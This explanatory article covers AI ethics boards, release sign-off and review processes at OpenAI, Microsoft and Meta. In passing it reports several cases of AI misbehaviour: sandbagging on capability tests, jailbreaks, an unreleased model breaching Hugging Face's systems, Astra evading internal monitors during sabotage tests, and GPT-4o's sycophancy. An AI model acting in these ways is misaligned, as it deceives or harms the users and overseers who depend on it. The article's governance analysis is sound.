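# AI ethics boards and engineering sign-off on models

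## What AI ethics boards and engineering sign-off are

An AI ethics board is a group that an organisation sets up to promote ethical behaviour in how it builds or uses artificial intelligence. Engineering sign-off is the recorded approval, by named technical owners, that a specific version of an AI model is ready to release. Both inform a company's go/no-go decision on whether to release a model. The board mainly considers what harm the model could do and whether the company should accept that risk. The engineers are responsible for the narrower question of whether this version works as intended and whether they can run it reliably and withdraw it if they have to.

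Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, define an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". This definition covers bodies with very different powers. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, describe an ethics committee that approves and monitors AI projects, whereas *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025) lists recommendations on design, development and deployment among a board's usual tasks. A committee can stop a project if its approval is required, but if it can only make recommendations, it needs someone else to act on them.

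The usual members of an AI ethics board are ethicists, lawyers, social scientists, data scientists and business leaders, sometimes with outside advisers. Lu and colleagues point out that even a mixed group may lack the expertise for a particular case.

### Four forms

People use "ethics board", or something close to it, for at least four kinds of body:

- An outside advisory council brings in experts who do not work for the company, such as the psychologists and other health specialists on OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025).
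- An internal review committee consists of employees who examine projects or releases, such as the Institutional Review Committee at the AI laboratory DeepMind, which had a key role in the release of its protein-structure system AlphaFold.
- A safety advisory group works under a frontier safety policy, a developer's written commitment to test its most capable models for specified dangers and to match safeguards to the results; OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leadership, is one.
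- A committee of the board of directors belongs to the body that legally governs the company, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does.

A single company can have several of these at once. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni protested their dismissal from OpenAI's safety staff. They addressed the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council together, as bodies responsible for overseeing safety.

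The bodies differ most in legal standing. OpenAI said when it announced its well-being council that the company remained responsible for its own decisions, but directors can replace senior executives. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware had made oversight by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the directors' committee, a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new business structure. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) described the committee's role as overseeing risk management and urged the rest of the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

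Meta's Oversight Board fits none of the four forms well. It is a separate legal entity and its decisions bind the company, but it rules on Facebook and Instagram content and has no authority over model releases.

### How a model ships

Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters, often billions of them, over a long computation. Engineers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. A chatbot then needs further training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers first train the base model on examples of ideal answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Teams test many small changes separately before combining them into one updated model.

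Testing can begin before a model is finished. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's frontier safety policy, staff select a checkpoint to test during development if their forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before anyone outside the company uses it. Internal deployment, meaning use by the company's own staff or systems, may come well before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment.

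A release candidate is the exact model, with its settings and safeguards, that a team proposes to ship. The settings and safeguards matter because the same parameters can behave differently with different instructions or filters. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on the software development life cycle, describes a release as a combination of application code, data pipelines and models whose versions must stay consistent with one another. Approval of one combination therefore does not automatically apply to the next.

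OpenAI's staff then evaluate the candidate on fixed sets of test questions in mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced model designers also spend time talking to it. Safety evaluations check its answers to malicious users and to people who ask about suicide or health. For frontier models, the company adds red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Some evaluations are blocking, meaning that a failure stops the launch, while others only track progress.

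The technical owners then sign off. In ordinary business settings this can be informal. *AI Application Operations* (2026) gives the examples of a project manager who decides with a data scientist's support and an automatic rule based on agreed service levels. For highly capable models, OpenAI requires a formal process in which staff authorise, document, test and approve changes to systems before deployment, and more than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure. Sign-off does not settle the go/no-go decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes that decision and accepts any residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards.

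After a "go" decision, engineers usually introduce the new model in stages. They may begin with a shadow deployment, copying live requests to the candidate and recording its answers without showing them to users. In a canary release, the candidate answers a small share of real requests. An A/B test divides users between two versions and compares the results. Under the scheme in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), a candidate takes over all traffic only after it has stayed within written limits for a set period at the largest canary share. The scheme applies to new parameters, hardware and serving software.

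The title of an interview study cited in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* gives the reason for this caution: "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". But canary releases come from conventional software engineering, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that there has been little formal study of applying them to models when the data is changing. If users' requests shift during the trial, the comparison between old and new versions may be misleading.

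After launch, staff monitor the model, and if it misbehaves they roll it back, which means restoring an earlier version. That can involve more than swapping one file, since the earlier model may depend on earlier data transformations or search indices. Job titles vary, but the work usually divides like this:

| Stage | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Research and training engineers |
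| Release candidate | The model and product teams that assemble the version |
| Evaluation | The review team, meaning staff who test models and write reports but do not decide on release; sometimes outside testers |
| Engineering sign-off | The technical owners of the model and of the systems that serve it |
| Go/no-go decision | A senior executive; in smaller projects, a project manager |
| Staged rollout | The engineers who run the service |
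| Monitoring | Operations staff and safety teams |
| Rollback | The engineers who run the service, usually on a manager's decision |

If an ethics board or safety advisory group reviews individual releases, it normally does so after evaluation and before the go/no-go decision. The teams that monitor models after release may be far removed from that review. In a February 2025 account of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that its preparedness team forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, while separate platform safety teams monitor models in use and pass what they learn back to the teams working earlier in the process.

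### One release from start to finish

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, went through most of these stages in one week of April 2025. It combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. No deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users by flattering them or endorsing what they already believe.

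OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well to it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. They began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. In its account, OpenAI does not identify who decided to launch the update.

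### Why the place of the review matters

A review matters only if its result can change the go/no-go decision. The GPT-4o testers had noticed something before the launch, but their impressions could not block it, and the company gave more weight to favourable numbers. More testing of the same kind would not necessarily have helped. The company later changed both what it tested and how a bad result could affect a launch decision.

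Reporting lines make this harder. The people who run a release usually report through research or product managers to the chief executive, and an ethics board is outside that line. Schuett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw while the research lead wants to release the model and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An ethics board could give that engineer a trusted contact. If the board is internal, however, its members are also employees and senior management can disband it, so its influence depends largely on good relations with the executives whose plans it may have to oppose.

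Still, there is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with management. Someone has to answer for the outcome, and *AI Application Operations* treats accountability for business results as essential to deciding whether a model moves forward. People without formal power can also influence the decision. Board members can publish their advice or resign, and employees can threaten to leave, which may worry a company that struggles to hire. But a member can resign only once, and all of these measures are too blunt for a routine release.

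A weak review can also do harm, because other teams that rely on the board's work may assess risks less thoroughly themselves. Schuett and colleagues consider this a particular problem when the board can do only a quick check.

### A short history

AI ethics boards have a precedent in research ethics committees, usually called institutional review boards in the United States. These committees review proposed research on human subjects to protect the participants, and some studies cannot start without their approval. They are common in medicine and the social sciences but rare in computer science. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an AI ethics board could play a similar role for models and publications, with a remit that goes beyond protecting research subjects.

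The corporate boards of the 2010s were mostly advisory. In *What is an AI ethics board?* (2018), the law firm CMS described their function as thought leadership and guidance, and asked whether a company that already had a compliance office needed a separate board. One of its examples was Lucid AI, a Texas company with about ten employees and an internal ethics board. Google set up an outside council in 2019 that lasted a week.

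From 2023, frontier safety policies tied review to measurements of what a model can do, an idea the evaluation organisation METR had introduced as "responsible scaling policies". OpenAI (2023) adopted the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 18 December that year and created the Safety Advisory Group with it. This gave reviewers a more definite job than interpreting ethical principles, but also a narrower one. The framework's 2025 version concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a sycophantic chatbot falls far below that threshold.

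Legal duties arrived in 2025 and 2026, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets them, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its own approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe harm, a much lower threshold than the *Preparedness Framework* uses. It also commits the company not to deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough.

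### Five design questions

Neither the older committees nor the newer policies settle how a company should build its board. Schuett and colleagues break the problem into five questions:

1. What are its responsibilities? A board might advise the directors, oversee model releases, support risk assessments, review risk management, interpret the company's principles or receive whistleblowers' reports. It can do several of these at once.
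2. What is its legal structure? An external board is a separate entity with a contract, which makes it more independent. An internal board finds it easier to get information but depends on management for its existence.
3. Who are its members? The company has to settle how people join and leave, what expertise they bring, and how much time they give. Size varies, from eight on Google's council to 22 on Meta's Oversight Board. Time may matter more: the first ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, had two official meetings a year, while OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of its launch.
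4. How does it make decisions, and do they bind the company? Voting rules can look like formalities, but a very high quorum may leave a board unable to decide anything, and a board that meets only when the company asks cannot respond properly to an emergency.
5. What resources does it have? It may need money, outside expertise and, above all, information. An external board knows only what is public and what the company chooses to share, and managers may leave out important facts or bury them in long documents.

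## Which models a board reviews and what evidence it receives

Large AI developers ship more models, features and updates than any committee could examine closely. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft alone put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through pre-release review, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). A company therefore needs triggers, which are written conditions for sending a release to review. OpenAI's main trigger is a model's capabilities, while Microsoft relies more on how people will use a product. The trigger also affects what evidence the reviewers see.

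### What triggers a review at OpenAI

OpenAI applies its *Preparedness Framework* to a new or changed deployment if the model could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing report covers the risks. A capability threshold describes an ability that would make severe harm meaningfully more likely. The company sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. In the first area, for example, a model reaches High if it can give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

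The framework gives four examples of deployments that need review:

- Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3.
- Any agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks by itself, that substantially advances the capability frontier. This includes significant agents that only the company's own staff will use.
- Any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. OpenAI might let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), publish its parameters or add a major feature.
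- Any incremental update or distilled model (a smaller model that learns from a larger one's outputs) with an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

Staff can discover an unexpected increase in capability only by testing the update, so they have to do some testing before they know whether a review is necessary. OpenAI usually assumes that a model it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold needs no additional safety measures. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but an error in assessing the original model can carry over to every model derived from it.

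If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. But someone must first notice that it is unclear, and the framework does not require staff to tell the group about releases they consider clearly out of scope. OpenAI gives o1 and o3 as examples of a "frontier model" in the framework but does not define the term.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* relies on the definitions in California and EU law, which include thresholds for computing power. After release, the company decides every six months whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. It may skip the update if their capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. It may also run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed.

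Some dangers arise before a model is released. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies evaluation during training, as well as before and after deployment, as a common feature of such policies. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

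### What triggers a review at Microsoft

Microsoft sorts uses of AI into three classes that call for extra care, which it defined in Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025):

- Restricted uses are subject to specific limits, usually on developing or deploying the system. The company's Office of Responsible AI defines them and updates the list periodically.
- Sensitive uses could have a significant impact on individuals or society. A team must notify the Office of Responsible AI and take additional governance steps.
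- Unsupported uses are foreseeable uses for which Microsoft did not design or evaluate the system, or which it advises customers to avoid.

A product needs a Sensitive Use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. For example, a system that prioritises access to healthcare could affect a person's life opportunities, and computer vision in public spaces could restrict human rights by discouraging people from assembling.

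Under these criteria, the same model could need a review in one product but not in another. The criteria also leave room for judgement. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, qualified for review because of its agentic capabilities, although none of the three criteria mentions agents.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. In its account of these reviews, Microsoft does not say how many products it rejected or sent back for changes.

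The larger stream of generative AI reviews starts with a few factual questions about the product. An employee answers them, and software sends the team to the requirements for the product's level of risk. Microsoft has added quality checks to this process because a wrong answer could send a team to the wrong requirements.

### Microsoft's 2026 standard

The requirements come from the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for AI, which the company first wrote in 2019 and has now reworked. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version. It has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and, for the first time, another for AI that other companies develop and Microsoft deploys.

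Microsoft's core requirements apply to every AI model, platform service or application, while its scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents and sensitive interactions. Microsoft can therefore respond to a new kind of product by changing one set of requirements without rewriting the whole standard. The scenario requirements for frontier models match a separate policy with capability levels much like OpenAI's, so Microsoft uses both kinds of trigger.

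Under the standard, teams identify, measure and reduce a product's risks both before and after release. Microsoft gives an example of why the later work matters. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in an audit log. A different logging system had captured the activity, so staff could search more than 90 million security logs to see who might have been affected. They found no evidence of harm to customers and repaired the fault.

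### The Capabilities Report

When a release falls under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group first receives a Capabilities Report. The report contains the results of automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, and any observations that should affect how the group interprets them. Staff decide in advance what score on each test would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold.

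The biology tests cover five stages in making a weapon, from the initial idea through acquiring materials to release. In some, the model has to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Others test whether it can use tools directly, for instance to order precursor materials online.

OpenAI wants these tests to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of the model. Staff use the model's most powerful settings and the best available scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and helps it work through long tasks. They also test a version that almost never refuses requests for safety reasons, since a refusal would hide an ability that an attacker might reach by getting round it. This version may have to be a separate variant, so the report may describe a different model from the release candidate. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may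 later find better ways to draw them out. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test (sandbagging). If this is a concern, the framework requires staff to find a test method that overcomes it or assume a cautiously high level of ability.

The framework does not identify who writes the report. OpenAI has said that measuring dangerous capabilities is the job of its preparedness team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still exists.

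After reading the report, the Safety Advisory Group can do one of three things:

1. It can determine that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards.
2. It can determine that the model has not crossed one and recommend no further action.
3. It can ask for a deep dive, meaning slower and more expensive research to check what the automated tests indicate.

A deep dive may involve laboratory studies, independent evaluators, or human experts who try to misuse the model. The group needs this option because the automated tests measure proxies for dangerous capabilities. A low score can help rule out a capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. The members therefore also consider how sound the test methods were and any other evidence.

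OpenAI's assessment of Astra, a model it was preparing to release in 2026, shows how the evidence can build up. In early August, internal evaluations indicated a large advance in coding and cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, given these results and expert assessments, the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools on that basis. Staff then gathered more evidence. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold, making it the first the company had placed at that level. Waiting for a definite finding would have delayed the extra monitoring by more than three weeks.

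### The Safeguards Report

If a model crosses a threshold, the reviewers need to know whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report for this purpose, with four kinds of information:

- the ways in which the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, with the safeguards against each
- how well those safeguards work
- the residual risk
- any important limitations of the report itself

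OpenAI allows three kinds of argument about how a model is protected against misuse by people. The first is that users cannot get dangerous help from the model because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its safeguards. Staff might support this with evidence of how much effort expert testers needed to break through, or how often jailbreaks appeared in earlier deployments. The second is that monitoring will catch harmful users in time, supported by evidence of how many attempts the monitors detect and how quickly staff respond. The third is that the company gives access only to people it has reason to trust. A report may combine these arguments if together they address every plausible known route to severe harm.

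A model might also cause harm without a malicious user, and then the report needs different evidence. OpenAI might argue that the model cannot carry out a harmful task alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that people and other AI systems would detect and stop it, or that it lacks the permissions or connections it would need.

Before 2025, OpenAI checked safeguards by rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards switched on. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. A model could score low on the old test just by refusing those particular questions, so a low score was weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

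The Safety Advisory Group considers both reports and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and suggest stronger ones or different deployment conditions. OpenAI's leadership then decides. The company expects most deployments to reuse safeguards from earlier ones, so the group may have little new material to examine.

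It is much less clear how sure the group must be. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened the requirements for "sufficiently" minimising a risk. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credits the new version with a more sensible structure but objects that its sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance required. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because two careful groups could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether the remaining risk was acceptable without either breaking a rule. A numerical limit would settle some of these disagreements, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate the probability of a rare attack using a new model.

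The framework allows but does not require the group to seek an independent expert's opinion on the evidence. The expert need not work in AI. A biologist may be better able than a machine learning researcher to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work. The company promises independent capability tests only if it thinks a deployment warrants them and they are "available and feasible".

### The review of an ordinary product

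Microsoft's review of Copilot Health used a very different kind of evidence. Copilot Health is a part of the Copilot assistant where people can ask medical questions and add their health records and wearable data. It went to a Sensitive Use review because health information is sensitive.

The product team and the Office of Responsible AI identified two main risks. The assistant might base an answer on poor medical sources, or it might answer without knowing enough about the person. Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks about calf pain but does not mention a recent long-haul flight. A factually correct answer could still be unsafe for that user.

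The team designed the assistant to ask follow-up questions to reduce the second risk. To improve the assistant's sources, the team judged their credibility using a published method from the National Academy of Medicine and added Harvard Health information cards on more than 500 common conditions and treatments.

The team ran large-scale automated tests that clinical and safety experts had helped design. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, assessed the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. Other testers looked for unusual cases in which it might fail. In May 2026 Microsoft released it to adults in the United States chosen to match the people in its user research.

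OpenAI's reviewers check whether a model has reached a set threshold, whereas Microsoft's team began by working out what could go wrong for the people who would use the product. Microsoft's approach can find problems that no threshold describes, such as the missing question about the flight. But outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped the release, because Microsoft's published case study gives no error rates and no standard that the product had to meet.

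### What falls between the two kinds of review

Some harms may not clearly fall under either a company's safety framework or its product review. OpenAI tracks a capability under the *Preparedness Framework* only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do with existing tools, and the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Discrimination in hiring advice would usually fail the last condition, since an employer can correct a decision. Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops slowly, so the harm is not immediate. Privacy violations and flattery like GPT-4o's rarely reach the required severity in any single case, even if they affect millions of people.

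OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework for these reasons in April 2025. It now handles political manipulation through rules for model behaviour, limits on how customers may use its products, and investigations of misuse. It says it also studies bias and emotional well-being, but neither of the reports that the Safety Advisory Group receives has to include the results.

The company's 2026 legal framework restored manipulation as a risk category, but without a developed test for it. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and prefers to monitor deployed systems. This makes sense because an influence campaign depends on many accounts acting together, which is hard to reproduce in a test of one model. But monitoring produces evidence only once people are using the model, which is too late for the original decision on whether to release it.

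Microsoft has a Sensitive Interactions Policy for AI that holds open-ended conversations, remembers users and adapts to them. The policy requires techniques to prevent these systems from behaving as if they were human, and it sets limits to help users avoid emotional entanglement. Microsoft's policy on frontier models also covers harmful manipulation.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects more broadly to a framework that applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. Reviewers who work from such a list may miss dangers that nobody thought to name. But asking testers to look for every possible harm gives them little idea of what to measure. OpenAI's five conditions make sense for deciding where to concentrate expensive testing, but they are a poor guide to everything else a company should examine before release.

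### When a company classes a model as out of scope

OpenAI launched the GPT-4.1 models on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the public report on tests and safeguards that usually accompanies its releases. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and that the company would not publish a separate card for it (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). Yet OpenAI said the new models beat some of its existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming.

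OpenAI may have run its internal tests even though it published no card for GPT-4.1. The company also had an argument for treating the release as low risk. It said that same week that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. If that was right, a less capable model was unlikely to reach a threshold. But without a card, outsiders could not check whether GPT-4.1 was less capable in those areas.

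A model that is not at the frontier can still create new problems for its users. The security company SplxAI tested GPT-4.1, and its researcher Jurinčić told CyberScoop that the team needed four or five hours to develop effective safety instructions for it. Jurinčić expected many businesses to upgrade from the previous model and thought those without security expertise would probably reuse their old instructions. OpenAI later made GPT-4.1 available to ChatGPT subscribers too. People inside OpenAI had already disagreed about whether GPT-4 Turbo, an updated model, needed a review.

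OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* the day after the launch. In it, the company promises to publish information about test results for "major deployments", but it decides which deployments are major, so the difficulty remains.

### When reviewers see too little

A board reviewing a release still depends on tests that other people chose. For GPT-4o, those tests did not cover sycophancy. At Microsoft, teams that develop lower-risk products usually do their own red teaming, and other staff check the results before launch. An independent team tests the products that the company designates as high risk. This puts specialists where they are most likely to matter, but if the company wrongly designates a risky product as lower risk, people who helped build it may also be the ones who test it.

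Companies can also collect too little information. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It has since extended the monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. Outside testers may notice what a company's own staff overlook. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

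Even good testers can miss problems when they have too little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for evaluations that had previously taken months. The newspaper's sources also alleged that the company ran many safety tests on earlier versions of its models rather than the versions it released. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety. If the allegation was correct, reviewers could have approved a release based on tests done before further training changed the model's behaviour.

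OpenAI says it relies more on automated tests because it now releases better models more often. These tests can keep up with a faster schedule. Laboratory studies and expert red teaming are much harder to speed up, but reviewers need them when an automated result is unclear.

### Meta's automated reviews

At the end of May 2025, NPR's Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to use AI for up to 90% of its privacy and integrity risk assessments. These assessments cover new features and updates on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and people had previously carried them out, as Fortune (2025) also reported. The plan included sensitive subjects such as AI safety and risks to young people.

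Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. According to TipRanks, Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". Meta also said that the changes would streamline decisions and that it had invested billions of dollars in user privacy. According to heise online's *Internal documents*, the documents made an exception for the European Union, where the legal requirements are stricter. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025) reported a former executive's warning that the company was creating higher risks.

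Both the reported figure and Meta's reply could be accurate. Most updates to a large social network are probably minor, and software may apply a familiar privacy rule more consistently than a tired reviewer. The harder problem is recognising which cases are novel. The system relies on answers from the team that wants to launch the feature. If that team misses a new risk, its answers may look routine, and the human experts may never see the case.

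## Who may approve, block or reverse a release

Reviewers at the large AI developers mostly give advice, and executives decide. METR lists accountability as a common element of frontier safety policies, meaning that companies plan some internal and external oversight of whether they follow their own rules. Who has the final say varies by company. At OpenAI, it is the chief executive. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and one designated officer, while Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required approval from an internal governance body.

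### OpenAI's decision rule

OpenAI sets out its decision rights in Appendix B of the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*:

- The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several functions, recommends next steps and gives its reasons.
- "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a delegate, makes every final decision.
- The board of directors may reverse a decision or require a different course "where necessary". Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from the leadership.

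The leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and the leadership may reappoint some of them. OpenAI says it aims to combine fresh perspectives with continuity. But short terms also let a chief executive who tires of a member's objections wait for the year to end. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a divided group can still give a recommendation.

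The group cannot delay a launch by withholding its advice. Appendix B lets the leadership decide without the group's participation and states that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This rule has a sensible purpose, since a few absent or undecided members could otherwise hold up an urgent fix. But it also appears to let a chief executive release a model before the group has given any advice. That would skip a review that the framework requires, which is different from overriding advice the group has given.

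The group approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. On safeguards and releases, however, it only makes recommendations, and OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". If a severe risk develops suddenly, staff can ask the group for a fast-track review.

An override should appear in the company's internal records, because OpenAI promises to document the reports that the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and they can report suspected violations. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for the release, but it does not promise to tell the public whether the group agreed.

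Changes to the framework follow the same procedure. The group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and then the leadership decides. The executive can therefore rewrite the rules that constrain their own releases, subject to the directors.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Under the 2025 revision, the company could consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Safety experts disagreed about the changes, though several praised OpenAI for publishing them.

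Under this exception, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released such a system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The announcement constrains OpenAI because outsiders can see it and object. The judgement about overall risk is much harder to check, and the leaders who make it also want to compete with the other developer.

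### Whether Astra changed the rule

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical capability. It also committed to halting further development once a model reached that level in cybersecurity, until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

Astra reached the threshold before the new framework was in place. When OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had met the threshold, it still linked to the April 2025 update. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. At the end of that month, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify" its safety practices for training.

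The decision rights from 2025 therefore appear to have governed the release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 had also referred readers to Appendix B for details of how the company governs deployment.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept to its halt condition. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Axios reported that a significant number of research workloads involving Astra also remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. Other work on Astra continued under the new controls. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these controls include encrypted checkpoints and a period of restricted internal use before wider access.

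OpenAI can reasonably argue that it specified adequate safeguards and stopped whatever did not meet them. That argument is weaker because the company worked out much of the standard while preparing to release the model, when it had the most to lose from a demanding one. The framework does not require the Safety Advisory Group to approve a Critical standard, so the leadership also had the final say on whether the new safeguards were good enough.

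OpenAI approved the release with conditions. It planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers at first, then extend access for defensive work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the safeguards and test results, including the finding that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. It does not identify who accepted the remaining risk or give the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

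Staff have more immediate power over models in training and internal use. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Under the rule OpenAI described in August, those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In a release decision, by contrast, the leadership may go ahead despite uncertainty.

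### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the strongest check on the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a release decision. Altman was a member when the committee was formed in May 2024. That September, OpenAI made it an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter. The company said management would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

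The committee's authority grew in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed the change, so OpenAI negotiated terms with them. Under those terms, the committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

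The committee could therefore hold back a model like the sycophantic GPT-4o update, whose faults fell outside the *Preparedness Framework*. The arrangement also has outside support that an ordinary company policy lacks, because OpenAI made its commitments to the attorneys general as part of a legal settlement over its structure.

The committee still depends on management for information, and its members are part-time directors who cannot examine every update. It is also unclear how often they have used their power. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee could request delays but declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release, citing confidentiality.

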